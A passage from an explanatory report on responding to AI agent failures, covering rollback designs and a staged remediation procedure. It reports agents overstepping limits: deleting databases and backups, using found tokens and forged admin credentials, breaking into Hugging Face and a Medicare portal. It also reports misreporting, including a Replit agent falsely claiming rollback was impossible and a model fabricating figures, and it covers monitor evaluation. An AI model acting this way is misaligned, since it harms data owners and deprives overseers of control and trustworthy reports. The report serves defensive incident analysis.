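In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They tested language models on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, contains 148 traces in which people marked the errors, and the best model scored 11%. Those models are now well out of date, so the scores are a poor guide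 to what current models can do.

Finding the first error remains difficult for any reader, because later steps often look wrong only because of it. One method is to halve the trace repeatedly. In a run of 256 steps, the investigator checks whether everything was still correct after step 128, then checks the middle of whichever half contains the change, and reaches a single step after eight checks. This works only if the fault stays visible after it occurs, as a wrong address in a database does. It doesn't work for a misleading note that the agent read at step 40 and used at step 200.

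The rerun test used for the Kellers' telephone number can also start in the middle of a run, just before a suspected step. Anthropic used it this way on its incident transcripts. When it added clues to Claude Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the missing information about authorisation was a plausible cause. Clearer signs that the target was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until Anthropic made the evidence unambiguous. Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the target was not real therefore explained less of its behaviour than it appeared to from the transcript.

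Restarts can also show that a good outcome was luck. In the third incident, a research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but in most of the restarted runs it carried on. Someone who read only the original transcript would have concluded that the model could be relied on to stop.

### How quickly a monitor would have raised the alarm

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for the tests in the July incident. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in, provided that someone stopped the agents. The alert that actually led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in.

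But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour before testing them on the July transcripts. The replay confirms that the monitors can recognise the incident they were tuned on. We can't tell from it how well they would perform when agents misbehave in a new way or describe the same behaviour in different words. A replay of an incident also contains little ordinary work, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the monitors would raise on a normal day.

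When Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents, the results depended heavily on the monitor. The safety filters of one released model would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, the filter for autonomous coding would have blocked two, and the monitors that read the reasoning would have missed the worst one. A fairer test would mix incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen with a large amount of harmless work. It should also have staff handle the alerts without knowing which are real, because people at OpenAI looked into the June and July alerts and still let the tests continue or resume.

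OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is safer, but a false alarm that takes longer to clear now interrupts legitimate work. Staff will therefore be tempted to clear doubtful alerts quickly if the monitor raises too many.

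## Which mistakes can be undone

Once staff know which step of a run went wrong, they have to find out how much of the damage they can still undo. After the customer merge, they can repair most of the database but can't recall the emails, and the repair gets harder each day employees keep working on the records.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if someone can return the affected data to its earlier state. Engineers call this a rollback. If an action takes a system from state *s* to state *s*′, a perfect rollback is an operation *U* for which *U*(*s*′) = *s*.

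An effect is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state, but a new action can offset the damage well enough. For example, a refund compensates for a wrong charge. The customer gets her money back, though her bank statement now has two entries and she went without the money for a week. An effect is irreversible if no available action can restore the earlier state or offset the damage well enough.

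A single action can have effects of more than one class. The Kellers' email gave its recipient false information about her own account, which a correction notice can offset. It also gave her another woman's address, and that disclosure can't be undone.

| Effect of the customer merge | Class | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 records read | Nothing changed, but the company can't reliably recall copies that went elsewhere | A list of where copies went |
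| 55 correct merges, with their deletions and emails | No repair needed | Confirmation that the pairs are right |
| Three wrong merges that nobody has edited since | Reversible | The earlier contents of the records |
| Two wrong merges with later edits | Reversible, with care | The earlier contents and a decision on each edit |
| Five wrong deletions | Reversible while a copy exists | The saved copies |
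| False account details in five emails | Compensable | A correction notice |
| Five addresses disclosed to strangers | Irreversible | No repair restores secrecy |

If the company had kept no copy of the deleted records, it could ask the five customers for their details again. This would compensate for part of the loss, but the customers might not answer, and they wouldn't know what employees had written in the notes.

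### Why the class changes over time

Suppose the company's mail gateway holds every outgoing message for ten minutes. If the agent sends the Kellers' email at 08:15, anyone with access to the gateway can fully reverse the action by deleting the message before 08:25. After delivery, the message is on another organisation's server, and the company depends on that organisation to remove it. Once the recipient has read the message, removing it no longer helps, so a tool call that was reversible at first can become irreversible within minutes.

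Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on how much access the repairer has. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, point out that software with full access to a file system or database can undo changes there, but may lack the operations to do so in a service such as Gmail. They suggest that software save a local copy of an email before an agent deletes it, which makes the deletion reversible but takes extra storage.

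Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on what other people do after it. Staff can easily separate a merged record until a colleague edits it. If an employee mails an invoice to the wrong address in that record, correcting the record won't undo the disclosure. A console should therefore replace fixed labels with a deadline or condition for each effect, such as "recallable until 08:25" for the email and "restorable until the last copy expires" for the deleted record.

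### Snapshots, version history and delayed deletion

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. It is the simplest protection, because nobody has to predict which data an agent will damage. Restoring one is also the least selective way to undo a mistake, because it discards all later changes, including correct work.

With version history, the system keeps the old contents each time someone changes a record or file. Staff can then restore one customer's record without touching the others. Programmers do this for code with a program called Git. The history takes up storage and covers only the data it has been turned on for. Using Git for a folder of code, for example, doesn't record changes to the customer database.

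Delayed deletion, or "soft delete", hides data and erases it only after a waiting period. Railway, which hosts software and databases for other companies, gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. According to Abdelwahab, who writes for the company's blog, the feature is harder to build than it looks because it involves real machines in a data centre. Railway uses the workflow engine Temporal, which records every event in each background process so that software can pause, replay or recover it.

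The waiting period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. A missing production database causes an outage within seconds, so 48 hours is usually plenty. The deletion of C-1873 might go unnoticed until the other Maria Keller places her next order, which could be months later.

### Staging changes before they take effect

Staging means collecting an agent's changes without carrying them out, so that a person or a program can check them first. In Railway's dashboard, a customer can add a service, change a setting and remove a database, then review all the changes together. None takes effect until the customer deploys them.

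Databases offer something similar through transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect, when the software "commits" them, or have no effect. If the merging agent worked inside a transaction, it could merge and delete all 60 pairs, and a reviewer could inspect the result before the commit. But other users may have to wait for the records involved, which is tolerable for a few seconds but not for several hours.

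Staging is most valuable for effects that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, because nothing is disclosed while the email is still in the queue. But an agent that has to email a customer, wait for her answer and then update her record can't finish while the email is on hold.

### Sagas: a compensating step for every step

Long tasks that span several systems rarely fit into one database transaction. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a long task into short steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and give the steps compensating steps *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the task fails after step *j*, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The full sequence is then:

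*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For the Kellers, the steps would be:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge C-1873 into C-1041 | Remove the second woman's details from C-1041 |
| 2 | Delete C-1873 | Restore C-1873 from the saved copy |
| 3 | Email a confirmation | Send a correction |

The repair starts with the correction, then restores C-1873, and finally removes the second woman's details from C-1041. In this order, "80 Station Road" is always in at least one record. If the software removed the details first and crashed before restoring C-1873, the address would be in neither. A compensating step can also fail halfway, so developers should make it safe to repeat, for instance with an idempotency key.

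In the original scheme, the last step needs no compensation because completing it means the task has succeeded. This assumption is too optimistic for agents. All three steps of the Keller merge succeeded, but the company later learned that the merge was a mistake. It therefore has to start the compensation itself and needs a compensating step for the email too.

A second weakness of sagas is that each step takes effect immediately, so other people can see and change the data before the compensation runs, as staff did with two of the five wrong merges.

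### Undoing the merge without losing later work

Suppose the merge happens on 1 October and the company discovers the five mistakes on 5 October. In the meantime, a Maria Keller calls, and an employee adds her new mobile number to C-1041. The father whose record was wrongly merged with his son's also calls to say that one of the addresses isn't his, and an employee deletes it from the merged record.

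If the company restores a snapshot from the morning of 1 October, it gets all the original records back. But it loses the mobile number, the father's correction and every order, payment and address change entered in the four days since. It also undoes the 55 correct merges, although the customers have already received emails confirming them.

A selective rollback undoes only the five wrong merges. To avoid overwriting later work, the software first runs a version check, comparing each record's current version with the one the agent left. The agent's change took C-1041 from version 7 to version 8.

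1. If the record is still at version 8, nobody has edited it since. The software restores the contents of version 7 and saves them as version 9, so that the history contains both the mistake and the repair.
2. If the record has a later version, the software compares the fields that the agent changed with those that people have changed since. If they don't overlap, it can restore the agent's fields and keep the later edit.
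3. If they overlap, the software changes nothing and asks a person to decide.

The software must perform the check and the repair in a single operation. Otherwise, an employee could save an edit between the two and lose it. A database command for the first case could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET addresses = '["12 Mill Lane"]', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'C-1041' AND version = 8;
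```

If C-1041 has reached version 9, the command changes zero rows and the mobile number stays as it is. The repair tool also has to count the changed rows, or it will report a repair that it did not make.

Three of the five merged records pass the check. The father's record falls under the third rule because the agent and the employee both changed the addresses. The Kellers' record appears to fall under the second rule because the agent didn't change the mobile number, but the software can't tell which Maria Keller called. If it was the woman from Station Road, her number belongs in C-1873, and an automatic repair would leave it in a stranger's record. After a wrong merge, a person should review every later edit, regardless of which fields it changed. Here the company has only two edits to review, and it could settle each with a phone call.

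A repair must also cover whatever followed from the mistake. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that records an agent's actions in a graph, linking each action to those it depends on. If an action fails, the system traces the later actions that depended on it, then rolls back or replans only those. In the customer merge, such a graph would link each merge to its own deletion and email, but not to the other 59 pairs. It would include the employees' two edits only if the system also added entries from the database's change log.

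### GoEX: letting agents act first and checking afterwards

Patil and colleagues made an early case for building undo into the software that runs agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code or command that will produce it. People can therefore let an agent act and check the result afterward, provided they can undo the action or limit the harm it could do. Limiting the harm, which they call "damage confinement", covers actions that can't be undone. For example, a user can let an agent read her email but not send any. They acknowledge that for some tasks, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

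The GoEX system pairs each action with an undo action. When an agent calls a web service, GoEX looks for the matching undo action in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Matching operations by name may not be enough. For example, the opposite of sending a Slack message is deleting one, but the deletion call may also need the number of messages to delete.

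Patil and colleagues accept that this method lets the model "be wrong at most once" for each new operation. That is reasonable if the agent is sending a chat message, but not if it is deleting the only copy of a customer's record. Developers who need a guarantee can fill the table themselves and restrict the agent to the operations in it.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. With "reversal", the change takes effect at once and a language model writes a second command to cancel it. With "versioning", GoEX holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Versioning guarantees that the change can be undone but performs worse, while reversal lets other users keep working. GoEX tests a model-written reversal on a small imitation of the database in an isolated environment. Because a language model also generates the imitation, it can leave out a detail that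 would make the reversal fail on the real database. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often the reversals work.

### STRATUS: undo as a way to try again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested whether undo makes agents better at their work. Their system repairs faults in cloud software. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it, and a fourth undoes failed repairs. They define the severity of the system's condition as a weighted sum:

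*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs its commands while no other agent may change anything.
3. It measures the severity again. If this is no higher than before, the repair stands.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent works backwards through a stack of recorded changes until it has restored the starting state.

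The severity may rise during a repair. In one example, an upgrade raises it from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the repair. A faulty upgrade raises it from 15 to 30, and the system returns to a severity of 15. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The researchers compared three versions on 13 repair problems, all using the language model GPT-4o.

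| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt, probably because each failure left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The exact percentages mean little because the test used only 13 problems and a model that is now old, but the gap between nine and three is large. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine. For eight problems in that set, it exploited a quirk of the test, where restarting the affected programs made the faults disappear. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out that restarting may not fix real faults.

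They also prove that no completed repair leaves the system with a higher severity than it started with. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent at a time makes changes. They acknowledge that exact restoration remains difficult in practice, especially for applications' internal state and interactions with outside systems.

The guarantee also covers only what *μ* measures. In the customer merge, the five wrong pairs would have raised no alert, broken no service guarantee and stopped no machine. Severity would have stayed the same, so STRATUS would have kept all 60 merges. Automatic undo works well for outages because the system can measure them, which it can't do for a plausible but false record.

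### Transactions for tool calls

Papers from 2026 extend the idea of a transaction from databases to everything an agent does with tools. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in common agent software, which treats an action as settled once the tool replies. If the run then fails, or another agent is working on the same data, some effects remain that should never have happened.

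Atomix records what a run reads and changes, and waits to commit until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. It holds back effects that it can delay, such as messages in a queue, and releases irreversible ones only at the commit. Reversible changes to outside systems may happen earlier. If the run fails, Atomix discards the effects it held back and compensates for the outside changes where possible. Mohammadi and colleagues report cleaner recovery from faults they introduced deliberately, and delays of only microseconds per call.

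Atomix claims to prevent premature irreversible actions only if someone has classified those actions correctly. If a developer marks "merge customers" as reversible and overlooks that the merge tool also notifies the customer, Atomix will let the tool send the notification too early.

*Cordon* (2026) checks more before a commit. It holds all external effects and examines them together with the agent's authority, the task's constraints and the record of which results led to which actions. Similarly, *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agentic transaction as a run that may commit only if it meets the conditions of its task and preserves all "semantic invariants", which are rules about meaning that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back the run's effects or compensates for them.

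This would help the company only if it could state a rule that software could check. "Every merged record belongs to one person" is the right rule, but software can't check it from two names and a telephone number. It could check a cruder rule, such as "Merge nobody with two current addresses unless an employee has confirmed the match." That rule would have held back the Kellers' merge and email, but also those of many customers whose records were correctly matched and who had just moved house.

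Companies can also buy rollback as a product. Rubrik, which sells backup software, announced Agent Rewind in August 2025 as a way to see what an agent did and undo its changes to applications and data. Such a product needs a copy of the earlier state and the access to restore it. After a mistaken bank transfer, it could restore the company's ledger, but the money would still be in someone else's account. The ledger would then be wrong, because it would be missing a payment that took place.

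### The Replit case: a false report that data was lost

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that offers browser-based programming tools. He wrote that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it not to make any more changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

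An agent's statement about recovery may be generated without any information about the host's backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent's statement, he might have rebuilt the data by hand, or made recovery harder by writing new data over the old. A unified view should therefore take the list of available copies from the backup system itself, along with the time of each copy and the result of the latest test restore.

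### When the backups disappear with the data

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it too. Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, used the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, he reported in April 2026 that the agent had deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, his hosting company. The outage lasted 30 hours.

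Railway has confirmed the deletion but describes what happened to the backups differently. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required. The agent used it to call an older interface that deleted data immediately, although deletions made through the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay. The deletion extended to the backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

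Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway's staff used. It is therefore confirmed that PocketOS could no longer see its backups, but not that they were permanently lost. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used, and now delays deleting backups too.

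In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to deploy changes to a website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a written description. The automation erased the database of a course platform, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that all the automated snapshots were deleted too. Fortune traces the cause to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, after which the automation treated the live system as safe to delete. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, helped him restore the database in about 24 hours, after he had upgraded to a more expensive support plan.

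Both customers recovered because their hosting company could restore data that they could not. Other companies can't count on this. A user named docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of help in a post on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside the database had removed its tables. The replies explained that the safeguards from the PocketOS case didn't apply and that Railway could do nothing without backups of that volume, the virtual disk that holds the database. Railway delays the deletion of a volume, but a command that empties the database leaves the volume in place, so the delay never starts.

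Version history can also disappear with the files if both are stored in the same place. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's report that Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files while cleaning up a test folder. The folder contained 614 pointers to the live files, and the clean-up followed them. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the Git history on the same computer, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not restore the files. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the case is unconfirmed, though the mechanism is plausible.

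The makers of a Swedish television series lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before its release, and their backup system failed too. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a newspaper whose sources blame an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", so the agent's role is in dispute. The raw footage survived, so the makers can compensate for the loss by cutting the season again, but they have to repeat months of work.

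A company can prevent most such losses by keeping at least one copy in a separate account whose credentials no agent can reach, and by blocking everyone from deleting that copy for a minimum period. The agent's inventory entry should also list the backups the agent can delete, since permission to delete a database may include permission to delete its backups.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

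Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how often agents take actions that can't be undone. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one from its context, including the instructions and the conversation before it. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

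The figure has several weaknesses. Staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, though they validated the classifications against internal data where possible. They couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make many small file edits count for more in a sample of calls than agents that complete a task in a few steps. The sample also covers only Claude calls from late 2025 and early 2026.

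More fundamentally, a single call often doesn't contain enough information to tell how reversible it is. The call that deleted PocketOS's database would have looked the same whether or not Railway had another copy. A file edit that looks harmless is hard to reverse if nobody keeps the old version. The 0.8% is therefore best read as the share of actions that a model classified as irreversible, and the true share could be higher or lower.

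Even if the estimate is right, this small share can cause most of the harm. Suppose agents make mistakes equally often in both kinds of action, and an irreversible mistake costs *k* times as much as a reversible one. With *p* as the share of irreversible actions, their share of the total harm is:

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.008, irreversible mistakes cause half the harm when *k* is 124, and 89% when *k* is 1,000. Such ratios are realistic, because reversing an unwanted file edit may take someone a minute, while sending a customer's medical details to a stranger can do far more harm than losing 1,000 minutes of work. Anthropic also notes that a single error among the rarer, riskier actions can have significant consequences.

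Irreversible actions are also concentrated in certain jobs. A coding agent may run for days without taking one. But 60 of the merging agent's 180 changes (33%) were emails, which can't be unsent. A company that relied on the average across agents would badly underestimate this agent's risk.

If irreversible actions are rare, though, people have time to check them. Anthropic argues against requiring human approval of every action, because this slows work down without necessarily making it safer. An agent that makes 1,000 typical calls a day would need about eight approvals if it had to ask only before irreversible ones. The merging agent, however, would request 60 approvals in a row, and an employee who finds nothing wrong with the first 20 emails will probably approve the rest without reading them. For this job, it would be better to hold all the emails until someone has checked the merges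 they are based on, while the merges and deletions are still easy to reverse.

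## The remediation procedure, from stopping the agent to telling those affected

Remediation is all the work after an error, from stopping the agent to removing the cause. Some mistakes will get through however carefully a company holds back risky actions, and staff can make them worse by responding in the wrong order. Restoring a backup too soon may erase the evidence of what the agent did, and if staff write to customers before repairing the database, a letter may go to the wrong person.

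### Nine steps and the reasons for their order

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes SP 800-61, a widely used general guide to handling computer incidents. Its third revision, from 2025, organises the work around the six functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It recommends results, such as containing an incident, protecting the integrity of the evidence and checking a backup before using it, and largely leaves their order to each organisation.

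Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing reporting processes are not enough to explain incidents involving agents. They want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Developers and deployers should keep this material and hand it over on request. A tool's description is especially easy to lose because a developer trying to fix the fault may rewrite it within the hour.

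The order below is consistent with both sets of advice.

| Step | Why it comes here |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Each further action can add damage |
| 2. Revoke its credentials | Someone may start the agent again, and copies of its keys still work |
| 3. Preserve the record | Repairs change the systems that hold the evidence |
| 4. Find the extent | Staff can't repair mistakes they don't know about |
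| 5. Repair | Saved copies expire, and later edits accumulate |
| 6. Check the repair | A repair tool can report success without changing anything |
| 7. Notify those affected | A full notice needs the extent and correct contact details |
| 8. Remove the cause | This can take weeks, and those affected shouldn't have to wait for it |
| 9. Decide whether to restart | The agent will repeat the mistake if the cause remains |

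The company sends the full notice in the seventh step. But if the people affected can protect themselves, it should send them a short warning as soon as it knows who they are, even if it has repaired nothing yet.

### What goes wrong when steps change places

An abrupt stop can leave a job half done. If staff kill the merging agent after it merges two records but before it deletes the leftover one, the customer is in the database twice with the same addresses, and the next billing run may charge her twice. It is usually better to let the agent finish the current pair and start no new one. But an agent that is attacking someone else's system has to stop at once. Staff can then use its trace to list the steps it left unfinished.

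Staff can also stop one agent and overlook others. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind that month's break-in at Hugging Face. It later found another version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests by type of agent, workload or task.

The company should stop the agent before revoking its credentials, unless the agent runs on a supplier's computers and revoking its access is the only way to stop it. An agent that is still running when its credentials are revoked gets an error message and may look for another way in. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had to find some earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and made the figures up when it still couldn't get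 them.

Staff also have to revoke anything that could produce new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of an internal software store. A signing key is the secret a system uses to sign its access tokens. The agents used it to create a new administrator token, so cancelling the old tokens would not have kept them out.

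A rollback can destroy evidence. If the customer database stores its change log alongside the customer records, restoring the snapshot from the morning of 1 October also removes the log entries for the merge and for the employees' two later edits. Before the rollback, staff should copy the log and suspend any automatic deletion. Similarly, on 5 July OpenAI took the compromised software store offline and preserved its storage before rebuilding it.

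The same episode shows the danger of restarting too early. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC that night, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt store. OpenAI had closed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks and could use a shared service to look for another.

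Removing the cause therefore takes more than fixing the fault that raised the alarm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting reports does not alone reduce risk, and that an investigation of a single incident should look for technical, organisational and contextual factors. In the customer merge, the agent took a shared telephone number as proof of identity, nobody had to check its matches, and the two Maria Kellers work for the same firm. An instruction to ignore switchboard numbers would have prevented the Keller mistake, but it wouldn't have helped the father and son who share a name and a family telephone. A check before merging records with different addresses would cover both cases.

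### Who holds each decision

A company has to assign these decisions before an incident, because the people involved have different interests. The agent's owner wants it running again, the owner of the affected system wants clean data, and legal staff may want to say as little as possible.

| Decision | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The security officer on duty or the agent's owner, without asking anyone else |
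| Revoke credentials | Security, after checking what else depends on them |
| Preserve the record | Security, with legal staff deciding how long to keep it |
| Settle the extent and approve the repair | The owner of the affected system |
| Notify | Legal or privacy staff, within a deadline set in advance |
| Restart | The agent's owner and security together |

One person should be enough to stop an agent, but two should have to agree to restart it. A mistaken restart can repeat the whole incident, which is worse than losing some working time to an unnecessary stop. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts also favours stopping when in doubt.

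OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause work, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a return to service. After the July incident, it decided on restarts workload by workload, with conditions on the network, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically approve restarts even for the less risky security tests.

In the customer merge, the manager of the customer database owns both the agent and the main system it damaged. She knows the data best, so she should direct the repair, but she shouldn't decide alone whether her own agent is safe again.

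### The customer merge, 5 to 15 October

The merge took place on Thursday, 1 October. The company's response begins the following Monday with a complaint.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mon 5 Oct, 09:10 | Maria Keller of Mill Lane asks why her confirmation lists 80 Station Road |
| 09:20 | The security officer pauses the agent, which has another run scheduled for that night |
| 09:35 | Security cancels the agent's database login and email key |
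| 10:00 | Security copies the trace, the logs, the 60 emails, the saved records and the agent's settings |
| 10:30 to 16:00 | The database manager's team checks all 60 pairs and finds five wrong ones, two with later edits |
| 16:30 | The privacy officer starts phoning the five people whose addresses the company disclosed |
| Tue 6 Oct, morning | The team separates three pairs automatically and the other two after asking the customers about the edits |
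| 13:00 | A colleague who took no part in the repair compares all ten records with the saved copies |
| 15:00 | The privacy officer sends full notices to the five and corrections to the recipients of the emails |
| Wed 7 to Wed 14 Oct | Developers add a check for differing addresses, hold all emails until a person has approved the merge, and test the new version on copies of the 60 pairs |
| Thu 15 Oct | The manager and security allow a trial run of ten pairs |

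The phone calls on Monday are worth making before the repair because some people may be in danger. For example, the email to the father disclosed his son's address, which the son may have had a reason to keep from him. But the privacy officer needs the saved copies of the deleted records to make these calls, because on Monday the live database still has only one record for the two Maria Kellers, and its telephone number reaches the switchboard at the workplace they share. She must therefore confirm which woman she has reached, perhaps by asking for a recent order number, before she mentions any address.

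The full notice to Maria Keller of Station Road might read:

> On 1 October we mistakenly emailed your address, 80 Station Road, to another customer because our software had treated your account and theirs as one. The email contained no order or payment details. We have asked the other customer to delete it, but we can't be sure that no copy remains. The accounts are separate again, and we enclose the details we hold about you so that you can check them. If someone having your address could put you at risk, please call our privacy officer on the number below.

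The notice doesn't name the other customer, because that would be a second disclosure. It also leaves out the common assurance that the company has "no evidence of misuse", since the company has no way to find such evidence. In its correction to the other Maria Keller, the company should ask her to delete the original email and should not repeat the address.

If the GDPR applies, the company must also report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That deadline is Thursday at 09:10, counting from the first call. The regulation lets a company supply the information in phases, so the company should report on time even if its investigation is incomplete.

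### Services Australia: a breach in June, an email in September

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into its portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to Parliament in November.

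OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of old runs and had documented it internally by 12 August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Guardian Australia report. The company gave notice at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day.

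OpenAI's email said that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials, and offered a briefing. This information was useful, but the email looked like an ordinary report of a flaw, the kind covered by OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. That form suits a researcher who has noticed a flaw without exploiting it, but OpenAI's own agent had already used this one to access the server.

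The agency's security team opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team began validating the flaw on Monday, 14 September, and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
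| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first person who dealt with it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

The 29 days are the hardest to defend, because OpenAI knew of the breach and the agency did not. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical matter and looked for "technical counterparties".

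Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even before it fully understood what had happened, and then work through the facts with them. As a first example, he said the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours because it now monitored models in real time during tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and promised regular updates to those affected.

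### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of models behaving in unintended ways. Until then, how OpenAI responded to an event had depended on how staff classified it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure, but regarded its agents' use of a German wiki as a research finding. OpenAI argued that the field had no clear standard for reporting such findings. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

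Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then choose one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
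| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, for complex cases that may involve third parties | None |

OpenAI intends to publish cases even before it has finished investigating or fixed the behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This improves on its earlier practice of collecting several findings for one report. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public.

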